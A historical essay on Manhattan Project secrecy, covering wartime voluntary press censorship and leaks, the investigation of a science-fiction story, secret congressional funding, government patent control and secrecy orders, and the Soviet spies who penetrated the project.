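Editors would not know to avoid writing about atomic research unless someone told them, but a list of forbidden subjects would show thousands of strangers what the government wanted to hide. When Bush proposed in February 1943 to add atomic research to the censorship code, Groves and General Strong, the head of Army intelligence, feared that the results "might be more detrimental than otherwise."

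By March, newspapers were reporting on construction contracts near Oak Ridge and near Pasco, the town closest to Hanford. On 30 March an officer of the Corps of Engineers told Howard about the atomic research, and the next day the officer asked Price for a complete press blackout. Howard answered that this was impossible because much of what the papers had printed came from public records and nobody could hide thousands of construction workers. He also thought that a heavy-handed ban would make reporters curious.

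Howard suggested sending a confidential note only to editors in Tennessee and Washington State, reminding them of the existing rule on secret weapons. The note could avoid mentioning atoms, but any editor near Oak Ridge or Pasco would realize it concerned the giant factories. Groves complained that Howard's draft revealed "entirely too much." A national note would not point to either site but would have to name the subjects. Howard kept insisting that voluntary censorship was the only way to keep the project out of the press, and the generals reluctantly gave in.

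In late June Strong met Howard and Elmer Davis, the head of the Office of War Information, to settle the wording. When Howard estimated how many people would see the note, Strong "whistled through his teeth." He suggested hiding uranium in a list of harmless elements, which Howard thought was "a swell idea." On 28 June Price asked every newspaper and radio station in the country to publish nothing about war experiments involving:

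- atomic energy, fission, atom smashing or atom splitting, under any name;
- military uses of radium or other radioactive materials, heavy water, high-voltage discharge equipment, or cyclotrons (machines that accelerate charged particles);
- polonium, uranium, ytterbium, hafnium, protactinium, radium, rhenium, thorium, deuterium, or their compounds.

The copy printed by the National Counterintelligence Center has "plutonium" instead of "polonium." This is surely a misprint, because outsiders were not supposed to know that plutonium existed.

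Ytterbium, hafnium and rhenium were presumably the decoys. They could not have fooled a physicist, who would have seen "fission" in the first item and known from prewar journals which element to look for, but most of the readers were not physicists. The trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* recalled in August 1945 that the note "sounded like Greek" and that science writers had immediately stopped discussing uranium-235. But within two days an AP staff member asked what the note was meant to hide, and a censor admitted when pressed that it covered things the War and Navy Departments were working on.

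The wording also left a gap, because Price had mentioned only war experiments and military uses. That October the office's radio staff cleared a Westinghouse script about a five-story atom smasher in Pittsburgh after removing a line about a new fuel the size of a walnut, because they thought the script described a peacetime subject. Groves was angry, and his security chief, Lansdale, came to the office to explain how sensitive the subject was. Price then told his staff to be "most cautious" with any mention of atom smashing.

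### Watching the papers

The District's own security staff also monitored the press, starting with a few leading dailies and eventually covering about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Several of the readers belonged to the Women's Army Corps. They looked for classified information and anything else that might draw attention to the project or help an enemy agent work out its nature. The newspapers they read were perhaps 3 percent of the country's total, and they saw an item only after it was in print.

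Local papers needed different rules. At Hanford the Army was taking over people's farms, and some owners went to court. If local papers had ignored this, their readers would have wondered why. On the censors' advice, Groves let papers near Hanford and Oak Ridge report local news as long as they did not reveal a site's purpose or link it to the rest of the project. District representatives visited editors and radio station operators to ask for their cooperation. Lieutenant Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran the Hanford site for the Army, spoke to local service clubs to counter rumors about DuPont.

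The Army tried to keep all mention of Los Alamos out of the press. This was more practical than at other sites because the laboratory was isolated and under military administration, but it still required silence from every newspaper in the country, including those whose editors had never heard of the site.

### Leaks in the newspapers and on the radio

In late 1943 a columnist in the *Washington Post* reported that a Senate committee under Harry Truman was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. A Spokane paper printed the item the same day, and the wire services picked it up. At almost the same time, Thomas Frazier, the general who ran the military draft in Tennessee, issued a statement about a new appeal board. He mentioned in passing that the board's area included the Clinton Engineer Works, which was secretly producing a weapon that might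 "be the one to end the war."

The AP sent out the remark by Frazier, who as a general looked like an appropriate authority. The censors learned of it 59 minutes later, when the Knoxville *News-Sentinel* called to ask whether it could print the story. They telephoned Lansdale, who got Frazier to withdraw his consent, and the AP asked its subscribers not to publish. Some afternoon papers were already on the presses, but most removed the item at their own expense. The censors also stopped the *Post* story before it spread widely. Officials caused several of the worst leaks in this way, and under the voluntary code editors had no reason to suspect a general's press release.

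On 13 March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published "Forbidden City," by the columnist John Raper, who had just vacationed in New Mexico. Wellerstein (2013) reprints the whole article in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*. Raper named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, and described the fences, mounted patrols and armed escorts. He identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He also reported that each mechanic was said to do only part of a job before passing it on, and that people had heard tremendous explosions. Local people told him the laboratory was working on poison gas, new explosives, or a beam that would stop the engines of German planes.

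Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, the post commander at Los Alamos, wanted the Army to deny the paper "certain privileges." But his security officer thought nobody could have prevented the leak, since Raper had probably combined gossip from Santa Fe with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. The censors stopped *Time* magazine from following up the story. Groves had Raper investigated and considered having him drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

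Radio was harder to control because nobody could recall a broadcast. In August 1944 Arthur Hale told about two million listeners on the Mutual network that the Army would split the atom and soon have a weapon, and he mentioned Pasco. The news service that wrote his script had not checked it against the censorship code, and nobody had made sure that Hale knew the rules. Hale told the Army he hoped the Germans had heard him and would surrender. The Army wanted to put a censor in every radio station. John Fetzer, who ran the Office of Censorship's Broadcasting Division, called this his "greatest fight with the military." His office talked the Army out of it and asked that all recordings of the program be destroyed.

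In September 1944 Groves's staff sent the censors a list of published references to the project and related subjects. Seventy-seven had appeared since the June 1943 note, or more than one a week. Jack Lockhart, who then headed the Press Division, defended the press by answering that there had been thousands of opportunities for such references in the same period. In an interview with the New York radio station WQXR, Wellerstein described a more embarrassing slip by the president of the University of California, which held the Los Alamos contract. The president said in a speech that the university had a big secret laboratory working on a death ray.

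### Investigating science fiction

The June 1943 note did not mention fiction. In August 1943, John Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, wrote to Cleve Cartmill, who had suggested a story about a "super-bomb." Campbell told him it was "fact, not theory" that researchers had separated pounds of uranium-235, and supplied technical details in several more letters. In Cartmill's story, "Deadline," published in the March 1944 issue, an agent goes behind enemy lines to destroy an atomic bomb. The agent's explanations of how the bomb works follow Campbell's letters almost word for word.

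*Beyond “Deadline”* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017) describes the investigation that followed. On 8 March a counterintelligence agent visited Campbell at his office, where Campbell lectured him on the long public history of atomic energy. Agents also questioned two of Campbell's acquaintances. One called the story "childish" and the other "pretty good," but both said that everything in it came from published sources. In California an agent recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and had his letter carrier ask him about the story. Cartmill boasted that he had written it without help. When another agent confronted him in May, he handed over Campbell's letters.

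William Parsons, the District's security chief at Oak Ridge, consulted his own technical experts, who apparently agreed that the information was public. Parsons still objected to Campbell's gathering it in one place and openly discussing steps that the project was taking in secret. The government sent Campbell a stern letter telling him to comply with the code, and he published no more atomic war stories for about a year.

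Parsons had a point about collecting scattered facts, since his own agents worked that way. But a German physicist could have learned almost nothing from "Deadline". Campbell had no inside knowledge, and his "fact" about the uranium was wrong. Six months after he wrote that letter, Y-12 had still produced less than one pound. If the Army had pulled the magazine from sale, the story would have revealed more, because readers would have learned that Cartmill had come close to something real.

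The censors seem to have understood this risk when handling *The Last Secret*, a 1944 thriller. They asked the publisher to be more careful but did not intervene when a paperback edition was about to appear, and Lockhart dismissed the book as "a load of poppycock." They were less relaxed about the Superman newspaper strip, and asked its publishers to stop mentioning atomic energy after it showed him facing the beam of a cyclotron in April 1945.

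### What an enemy could have learned

Price called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war," according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. The same article cites Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington.

Wellerstein considers Raper's article the worst of the press leaks, even though it never mentioned an atomic bomb. Oppenheimer's name would have suggested theoretical physics to anyone who knew the field, and the guards and explosions showed that the work was important and military. Hale's broadcast was arguably as bad, because he linked atom splitting to the Army and a place. A German analyst with Raper's article, Frazier's statement and Hale's script could have concluded that the Americans were building an atomic bomb and had major sites in New Mexico, Tennessee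 and Washington State. The three sources did not reveal how the plants worked, how much material a bomb needed or when one would be ready.

There is no evidence that anyone in Germany or Japan put these reports together. Wellerstein told WQXR that Axis intelligence in America was poor, and that the accurate rumors were lost among others about freeze bombs and similar inventions. The project therefore benefited from luck as well as care. The censors probably helped by stopping the wire services and *Time* from repeating the leaks, since a spy was more likely to miss one article in Cleveland than the same story in every paper.

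### William Laurence

By 1945 Groves needed someone to write the announcements for the day the bomb was used. His first choice was Lockhart, who said the censorship office could not spare him and suggested William Laurence, a science reporter at the *New York Times*. Laurence had twice asked the censors to clear stories about uranium-235. After the second refusal, his editor warned Lockhart that Laurence would "commit suicide" if another paper got the story first. Laurence had also described the promise of atomic fission in the *Saturday Evening Post* in September 1940, and Army officers later asked libraries to take that issue off their shelves.

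Laurence joined in the spring and visited Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. Groves gained a skilled writer and no longer had to worry about what the best-informed reporter on the subject might publish. Bush had proposed treating physicists in much the same way in 1942. Laurence was working for the people he would soon write about, though accounts of the arrangement differ. Sweeney says the *Times* gave him a leave of absence, while Common Dreams' *The Hiroshima Cover-Up*, a critical article from 2005, describes him as on the War Department's payroll while still reporting for the paper.

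Laurence's first job was the July test in New Mexico. According to Sweeney, Price had warned the project that the newspapers were bound to report it if the bomb blew off "one corner of the United States," and he suggested having press releases ready. Laurence wrote four. In the mildest, a loud explosion had done no damage. In the worst, it had killed many people, including leading scientists. Laurence was going to watch the test, so he would have been among the dead.

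After the test the Army announced that an ammunition dump had exploded. Reporters found witnesses anyway, including a blind woman who was said to have asked about the brilliant light. Lansdale wanted to suppress these stories, but the censors persuaded him that a big explosion always produced fantastic accounts and that a ban would look suspicious. Papers across New Mexico printed the news, but East Coast papers ignored it.

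Until then the censors had mostly asked newspapers to leave things out, but this time the Army gave them a false story. It told people living nearby that there was nothing to worry about, although the test had released radioactive fallout, as The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb* points out. The need to keep a coming attack secret could justify a cover story, but this one also kept local people from taking precautions.

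In the last days of the war, the Army and the White House asked Price to have journalists continue censoring themselves about the bomb after his office closed. He refused. The Smyth Report, which the government published that August, ended most of the press's silence.

### How Congress paid

At first the money came from the Army's "Engineer Service" budget, where it was hard to notice. In early 1944, the project's leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning that July. This was too much to take from existing funds without an explanation, so they decided that a few members of Congress had a need to know. Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and General Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

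On 18 February 1944 the three men met Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. Stimson described the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the bomb's likely power, and Marshall described the bomb's place in the strategy for winning the war. The congressmen promised to get the money through committee without disclosing its purpose. In June Stimson and Bush gave the same briefing to four senators: Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Seven of the 531 members of Congress now knew what the money was for. Most of the others accepted their leaders' word that the work was secret and necessary.

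In late 1943 the War Department talked Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, out of visiting Oak Ridge. When it asked for another year's money in February 1945, this time under the heading "Expediting Production," he wrote to Stimson to complain. His letter, reproduced in *Documents from Restricted Data*, repeats rumors that Conant and other scientists had sold the president on "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product could destroy Berlin. Engel found these claims far-fetched. He threatened to oppose the budget and make his concerns public unless someone told him more.

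Stimson refused to tell Engel the secret but needed him to keep quiet. Stimson enlisted John Taber, another Republican on the committee, and together they persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor. In return, they promised him a visit to some of the project's "outside installations." Stimson and Groves expected more such demands, so they went to Oak Ridge on 10 April to prepare for a congressional inspection. Roosevelt's death two days later delayed the inspection. In May Groves and Nichols led Engel, Taber and three other members of the committee around the site for two days. The congressmen came back satisfied that the money had been well spent and ready to support the next budget. No senators inspected a site until after Japan's surrender.

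Engel's letter is a good argument for keeping the subject out of open debate. If he had read the rumors in it aloud in the House, newspapers would have reported them, and they were closer to the truth than anything Raper heard in Santa Fe. The arrangement also had some democratic basis, since the leaders of both parties knew what the money was for and could have refused it.

But the leaders heard about the project when construction was close to its peak, and everything they knew came from the men asking for the money. Groves guided the inspection, which took place after Germany's surrender and concerned wasteful spending. Nobody asked Congress whether the work should continue once Germany was out of the war, or how the United States should use the bomb. Wellerstein's summary for WQXR was "There was no oversight. There was no debate." Given the briefings, the first claim is slightly too strong,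 but the second is accurate for Congress as a whole. The leaders kept their promise of silence, so a small committee with the right to inspect the plants from 1943 would probably have added little risk. It would also have given someone outside the project a chance to question Groves before he had spent most of the money.

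## Secret patents and government ownership of inventions

The project's leaders also worried that a company or a private inventor might own the rights to part of the bomb. To prevent this, they filed patent applications on it, even though a patent normally requires making the invention public. The inventor publishes a description of the invention, and in exchange the government gives him the exclusive right to it for a limited time. Others can learn from the description at once and use the invention freely when the patent expires.

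Under a secrecy order, the Patent Office withheld the patent and the inventor could not disclose the invention. Congress had introduced such orders during the First World War and revived them on 1 July 1940 in Public Law 700 (Daniel Gross, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, 2022). The law covered any invention whose publication might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense." At first, an inventor who broke an order lost only his patent rights. A year later, Congress added penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and banned filing abroad without permission. A 1942 amendment kept the orders in force for as long as the country was at war. The inventor could offer the invention to the government and seek payment for its use if he eventually got a patent, but he could not appeal the order.

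The project's leaders wanted patents as protection against people who could sue in an American court, not against enemy countries. The law professor Randal Picker (2014) remarks that nobody could have expected a country to attack the United States while respecting its patent rights. The leaders had reason to worry about lawsuits, because some of the basic ideas were older than the project. French physicists had applied for patents on reactors in 1939, and according to Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, their American application prompted Bush to start censoring patents. An outsider who had never heard of the project might also patent something it was already using, and a scientist who owned a key invention might use it to influence government policy. In a story published by WVIA (2008), a public broadcaster, Wellerstein described the government's aim as "a patent monopoly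 on an entire brand new industry."

In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt directed that the project be controlled through patents as much as possible. No law yet dealt with atomic energy, and Bush and Groves could not know what Congress would pass after the war, but patent law already existed and included a provision for secrecy. Wellerstein concedes in *Patenting the bomb* (2008) that patents now look like an inadequate, and perhaps unnecessary, way to control the atomic bomb.

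### Captain Lavender's office

Robert Lavender, a retired Navy captain and attorney, advised Bush on patents at the OSRD and then ran the Manhattan District's Patent Division as well. The patents volume of the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History* describes how his office worked.

It started with the contracts. Many early OSRD contracts let a contractor apply for patents on its inventions and keep them, while the government received a license for military use. After Roosevelt's directive, Lavender's staff renegotiated these contracts, with effect from their original dates, so that a government officer alone decided whether to file and who would own the result. Later contracts varied with the work:

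- A contractor doing basic research had no guaranteed rights to its inventions.
- A company that needed a good deal of secret information to do its work kept at least a nonexclusive license for uses outside the project.
- A company doing mostly routine production kept at least the sole license for outside uses.
- A supplier of standard goods did not have to assign any inventions.

General Electric at first insisted on owning any invention that was not important to the project, while DuPont insisted in its Hanford contract on keeping no patent rights. DuPont also wanted a representative of the University of Chicago to confirm that each invention was a DuPont employee's own work, presumably so that nobody could accuse the company of taking the scientists' ideas.

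A contractor could give the government only the invention rights its employees had signed over, so Lavender's office also checked the employees' employment agreements. Soldiers and government employees had to assign any invention related to the project to the government. Before a contractor received its final payment, it had to certify that someone had searched its laboratory notebooks and reports for unreported inventions.

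The Los Alamos patent office opened in July 1943 under Captain Ralph Carlisle Smith. According to Turchetti's *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (2006), Smith told the scientists to keep workbooks that could serve as evidence in court. Anyone leaving the laboratory had to declare that he had made no unrecorded inventions. Smith's office handled about 500 cases. Eighteen were based on inventions by Fermi, and the government got each for a symbolic dollar.

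Staff at the sites and in Lavender's central office in Washington usually shared the work of preparing a patent application. A scientist or engineer working as an "invention reporter" wrote up the invention at the site. The Washington office gave the report a number, searched earlier patents and publications, and decided whether the invention was patentable. Attorneys at the site, whom the District had screened for loyalty as well as ability, then drafted the application, and the Washington office checked it for overlap with other cases before filing it with the Patent Office. If the staff doubted whether a minor invention was worth the trouble, they filed anyway, partly because an issued patent would at least count as a publication and make it harder for someone else to claim the same invention.

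The District then asked for a secrecy order on nearly every application. Designated examiners handled the sensitive ones, and the Patent Office kept the most secret in separate safes. Lavender's staff also kept the assignments, which transferred ownership to the government, out of the Patent Office's records until a case required them.

Lavender had a conflict of interest because he filed the government's patent applications and also signed the OSRD's recommendations for secrecy orders on other people's. If he had read a private inventor's application, he could have copied its ideas into a government application. Technical aides therefore read the outside applications and told him only their recommendations. The District's historians say the office followed this rule scrupulously, but private inventors had no way to check.

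The historians counted the office's work up to 31 December 1946.

| What they counted | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions docketed | 5,600 | Every reported invention with a case number, patentable or not |
| Inventions searched | 3,700 | Those the staff compared with earlier patents and publications |
| Inventions approved for filing | 2,100 | Those the office had decided to patent |
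| Applications filed | 1,765 | About 1,250 in the United States, 257 in England and 258 in Canada |

Wellerstein's summary gives 2,100 as the number of applications filed, but in the District's figures that is the number approved. The British and Canadian applications duplicated American ones, so by the end of 1946 the government had filed applications for only about 1,250 different inventions. The larger figure of 5,600 is a better measure of how much information the office collected.

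### The Fermi-Szilard reactor patent

The contract clauses worked well for inventions made while the government was paying the inventor, but they did not cover earlier work. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. On 4 December 1942, two days after the first reactor ran in Chicago, a military administrator asked him to file a patent on the chain reaction. According to Turchetti, Szilard first wanted to know the policy on inventions "made and disclosed before we had the benefit" of government money. Compton referred him to Lavender.

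Szilard hoped that owning the patent rights would give him more say in how the project was run. When Groves made him choose between the rights and his place on the project, he gave up the rights because, according to Wellerstein, he thought he would have even less influence outside the project.

In 1943 the War Department paid Szilard $15,417.60 for inventions he had made, alone or with others, before 1 November 1940. Turchetti, citing Szilard's biographer William Lanouette, says that Szilard limited the payment to his expenses plus a customary one-dollar fee because he thought the chain-reaction patent was worth much more. The odd sum looks like a reimbursement. When Szilard raised the matter again after the war, the Atomic Energy Commission replied that the negotiations had been long and that he had had his own lawyer. The letter, in Szilard's papers, does not mention Groves's ultimatum.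 A lawyer could help Szilard with the terms, but he would still lose his place on the project if he refused to sign.

The patent attorneys began work on the reactor application about six months before there was a working reactor, according to Argonne National Laboratory, the Met Lab's successor. They expanded it as the project built more reactors, until it covered the Chicago pile, the experimental reactor at Oak Ridge and the production reactors at Hanford. They filed it on 19 December 1944, naming Fermi and Szilard as the inventors. The Patent Office issued the patent, *Neutronic Reactor* (Fermi and Szilard, 1955), on 17 May 1955, six months after Fermi's death. Roland Anderson, formerly Lavender's deputy, sent Szilard a copy and thanked him for "reporting the subject invention."

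In October 1956 the commission sent Szilard a list of his 17 cases. Only the reactor patent had been issued. The Patent Office had approved an improved cap for uranium fuel slugs in June 1953, but the secrecy order on it was still in force.

Other early inventions cost the government more. Fermi and his colleagues in Rome had discovered in 1934 that slowed neutrons cause more nuclear reactions, and their American patent on the method was issued on 2 July 1940, the day after Congress revived secrecy orders. The patent was already public, and reactors depended on the method. Fermi and Segrè wanted the government to buy the patent, but they could not tell their business partner, Gabriello Giannini, why it had suddenly become so valuable without risking prosecution under the Espionage Act. In October 1945 Bush agreed to a price of about $900,000, but the purchase fell through, and in 1953 the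 Atomic Energy Commission paid $300,000.

The fundamental patents on plutonium took about as long to settle. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley had done most of the work before it had an OSRD contract, and the inventors, the University of California and Bush all wanted the rights. The commission eventually paid each inventor $100,000. These disputes suggest that the project had reason to fear private ownership of essential patents, and they show that the contract clauses were weakest for the oldest and most basic discoveries.

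### A file on every part of the bomb

Attorneys had to learn how an invention worked to describe it properly, so Lavender's office had to bring together information that the need-to-know rules kept separate. Its master chart divided the project's processes, "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb," into 493 classes. The office also kept copies of research reports and indexed the inventions by subject, contractor and inventor. A spy with access to these files could have learned about several plants without visiting them.

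The District also tried to apply compartmentalization to the patent staff. Each field group handled only the work of its own area. At Oak Ridge, which had several kinds of work, the group's head and perhaps one other attorney had clearance for more than one. Only the head of the field group, one assistant and three senior people in Washington could take part in a few "super" secret cases.

These rules protected the field offices better than the central one. The central office in Washington had to compare inventions from different sites, because teams that were not allowed to talk to each other might invent the same thing. It found 89 such conflicts. The District's historians write that compartmentalization made the office harder to organize, but elsewhere they write that it caused the staff no "particular hardship." Their account mentions no leak from the patent files. Still, the project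 accepted a serious security risk to keep legal control after the war.

Issuing the patents caused another problem, because issued patents are public. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons, so government lawyers described some bomb parts as if they were general devices. Lavender's office applied for a patent on a pressure switch in January 1946, and the Patent Office granted it in 1967. The patent covers bombs of any kind, but Wellerstein recognized the cable harness in its drawings as the one on the Nagasaki bomb.

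Other applications stayed secret for much longer. In September 1945 the office filed one for James Brusie's method of measuring how much a fluorine gas had corroded nickel. The method probably came from the work on K-25. The government renewed the secrecy order every year until 2003, and the patent was issued in 2004, after Brusie's death.

### What secrecy orders did to later invention

The bomb patents were a small part of a wartime program of patent secrecy. The Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, on roughly one in 25 applications, for inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber. Examiners passed possible cases to technical staff from four government agencies, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order. At the end of November 1945 the Patent Office canceled nearly all the orders at once, but the OSRD made sure the atomic applications stayed secret.

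Gross used this sudden end to study the orders' effects. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the government kept them secret much longer. His results therefore concern ordinary companies and inventors under the same law, and apply to the bomb project only by analogy.

He first compared companies' patenting before and after the war and found that those with a larger share of secret applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting there. By his estimate, a company with all its wartime applications in a field under secrecy orders was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than one with almost none, after allowing for their prewar records. The effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and for those without OSRD contracts, which had no government customer for inventions they could not sell elsewhere. Some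 companies may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets, which would not appear in patent records.

Gross also looked for effects on sales, using DuPont's product catalogs. New chemical terms from the titles of secret patents were almost entirely missing from the 1944 and 1946 editions, while about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence comes from one company, and its customers may have found substitutes, but the timing fits the secrecy orders.

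To measure the effect on other inventors, Gross counted how often later patents cited the secret ones. The government tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so comparing them directly with ordinary patents would be misleading. Gross instead relied on differences in how long secrecy lasted, since applications from 1940 could stay secret for five years while those from early 1945 were released within months. He compared each year's secret patents with ordinary ones of the same year and type. Among companies without OSRD contracts, secret patents from 1945 were, relative to ordinary ones, about 13 percentage points more likely ever to be cited than those from 1940. He found no such effect for OSRD contractors, who could get permission to share an invention with military suppliers. The gap was largest for citations from inventions made three or four years later and then faded, which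 suggests that long secrecy delayed work building on these inventions but did not permanently prevent it.

The orders seem to have kept inventions out of print. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents through other patents and the books that Google has scanned. Use of these words jumped in 1945, when the orders ended, while words from patents that officials had considered but not made secret showed no such jump in the books. Military classification was also in force during the war, so the patent orders may not have been the only cause. Counts of published words also cannot detect spying, because spies have no reason to publish what they learn.

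## The spies who got through

At least six people who worked on the bomb passed information to the Soviet Union, and the Manhattan District's security force caught none of them. Historians learned about several only decades later. In the Venona program, American codebreakers decrypted some of the cables that Soviet intelligence officers sent between 1940 and 1948, and the government released the results in 1995. More evidence came out in 2009 in the notebooks of Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist who had copied extracts from the archives of the KGB, the Soviet state security service. Very little has come out of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The historian John Earl Haynes says in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* that nobody has matched some of the cover names in the cables to real people, so there may have been more spies.

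| Source | Post | Route in | Spying on the project | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theorist, New York and Los Alamos | British mission, with British clearance | 1941 to 1949, partly from Britain | Venona cables; he confessed in January 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | Recommendation from Harvard professors | From October 1944 | Venona cables, public in 1995 |
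| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | Army assignment | Late 1944 to 1946 | His courier's confession in 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Army assignment | Dates uncertain | An FBI informant in 1955, public in 2019 |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety technician, Oak Ridge and Ohio | Army assignment | Until 1946 | The FBI learned of it years after he had left for Moscow |
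| Alan Nunn May | Physicist, Montreal, with visits to Chicago | British clearance | 1945 | A Soviet defector in September 1945 |

### How they passed the checks

Britain vouched for Fuchs and May, and the Army accepted its assurances. Fuchs had been a Communist student in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. The next year the German consul in Bristol told the city's chief constable about his politics, but the tip came from the Nazi police, and British officials gave it little weight. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist at Birmingham, wanted Fuchs for Britain's bomb research. Officials first instructed Peierls "to tell him as little as possible," according to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*. Peierls replied that Fuchs would be useless to him without knowing exactly what the work was for; there was "no half-way house," he recalled in a passage quoted in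 Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*.

Fuchs got his clearance. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) says that MI5, the British security service, had concerns, but that Peierls vouched for him. Fuchs started work in May 1941. A document from the Soviet archives, which Spartacus Educational also quotes, lists him as a source from that August.

When Fuchs came to the United States with the British mission in late 1943, Britain assured the District in writing that he was trustworthy. According to the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's staff study *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), the District did not ask for the evidence behind this assurance because Britain was a sovereign nation. Nor did it ask the FBI to investigate him. The study partly supports Groves's later complaint that the British had lied. In 1941 they knew that Gestapo reports had named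 Fuchs as a Communist, but had no way to check the charge. During the war, Britain cleared many scientists with communist sympathies whom it would have refused in peacetime. Groves took a similar risk with Oppenheimer, but he had read Oppenheimer's file and never asked for Fuchs's.

Hall had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, and his professors recommended him to the project. The other three arrived through the Army's Special Engineer Detachment. Koval, born in the United States to communist parents, moved with them to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s, took an engineering degree in Moscow and joined the GRU. He later returned to the United States under his own name. When the Army drafted him, he left the Moscow degree off his forms and did very well on the technical tests. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that Koval's assignment to the bomb project was "sheer luck."

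All six had communist sympathies. Lansdale's investigators were right to look for these, but in every case they failed to find them or to act on them. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at sixteen. According to the Nuclear Museum interview, Army counterintelligence had identified his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, as a party member, but apparently nobody connected the two men. Fuchs gave officers even less to notice. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reports that he was known for obeying security rules scrupulously and for guarding his language around people without clearance. The District's many investigations of unlocked papers and loose talk would have drawn attention away from him.

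### Fuchs's two jobs

Fuchs learned about enrichment by doing his job. In New York in 1944, he worked on gaseous diffusion, the enrichment process for K-25, and was one of three British scientists with complete access to Columbia University's work on it. On a June 1945 form quoted by the Los Alamos historian Carr in *Oscar Seborer* (2020), Fuchs wrote that he had "developed the theory of the control system" for a gaseous diffusion plant.

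In February 1944 Fuchs met his courier, Harry Gold, an American chemist. The GRU had arranged for Fuchs to carry a book and a tennis ball and for Gold to wear gloves and hold a third glove. KGB officers, who had just taken over the case, complained among themselves that no signal could be more foolish. The meeting still went smoothly, and Fuchs began handing over research from Columbia. In August he moved to Los Alamos, and for several months the KGB did not know where he was. Gold found him again when Fuchs visited his sister, and later traveled to New Mexico to collect his reports. Distillations' *Harry Gold* (2019) describes a meeting in Santa Fe one evening in September 1945, when the two men drove into the mountains and talked in a parked car.

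The Army's official history, as reproduced by the National Counterintelligence Center, says that Fuchs first passed information on the bomb in June 1945. This is nearly four years too late and omits everything he gave away about gaseous diffusion. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* says he volunteered in 1942, and Haynes, speaking from memory, put it in 1943. The Soviet document is the best evidence because it comes from the service that ran him. In his 1950 statement, extracted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs says he at first meant only to tell the Russians that work on an atomic bomb was under way.

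By 1945 he was telling them far more. At Los Alamos he worked in the Theoretical Division, where he studied implosion and calculated the energy of the explosion. According to Carr, he was one of very few people who thoroughly understood how the explosives compressed the core. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the wartime laboratory, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that Fuchs gave the Soviets a complete drawing of the Nagasaki bomb, with the lens design, dimensions and mass of plutonium. A theorist needed most of those figures to calculate how the bomb would behave.

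Because the laboratory allowed open discussion among its scientific staff, Fuchs could attend meetings across the divisions, and Carr thinks he knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he also took part in a 1946 conference at Los Alamos that reviewed hydrogen bomb designs and suggested further work. Someone in his position might have learned about plutonium chemistry or the firing circuits only at meetings with other divisions, but he did not depend on those meetings for the theory of implosion.

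### Hall, Greenglass and Seborer

Hall did not know what the project was until he reached Los Alamos in 1944, where he worked on experiments for the implosion bomb. That October, on leave in New York, he went to considerable trouble to find a Soviet intelligence officer and offer his help. His college roommate made the first trip to New Mexico to collect his information. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Hall's disclosures came before those of Fuchs. This is plausible for information from Los Alamos, because Gold had lost touch with Fuchs that autumn. The Department of Energy describes Hall's implosion data as an important supplement to Fuchs's and a confirmation of it.

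Hall's degree qualified him for the colloquium. Nobody has established how much of what he passed on came from there and how much from his own experiments. He was a junior member of one group, so he probably relied more than Fuchs did on general discussion for an overall picture of the bomb.

Greenglass could not attend the colloquium. He machined molds for the explosive lenses without knowing that they were for an atomic bomb until his wife told him. She had heard it from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who belonged to a Soviet spy ring. Soviet intelligence had briefed Rosenberg about the project, and when he heard that Greenglass was doing secret work in New Mexico, he guessed what it was.

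Greenglass testified that he gave Rosenberg sketches of the lens molds in January 1945, according to Famous Trials. That summer he supplied a crude sketch of the whole implosion bomb and twelve pages of notes, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports. He also listed scientists at the laboratory and people he thought might agree to spy, and tried to recruit a fellow soldier, William Spindel.

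Greenglass worked on the lens molds, but he also sketched the whole bomb, which was outside his job. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded from his testimony that he had obtained information "far beyond the scope of his assigned duties." He presumably got it from talk in the shops, which rules about the colloquium could not prevent. But he understood only fragments. When a Soviet official in New York asked him for a mathematical formula for the lenses, he could not supply it. When Gold later proposed a second visit to Greenglass, Gold's Soviet superior said it was not worth the trouble.

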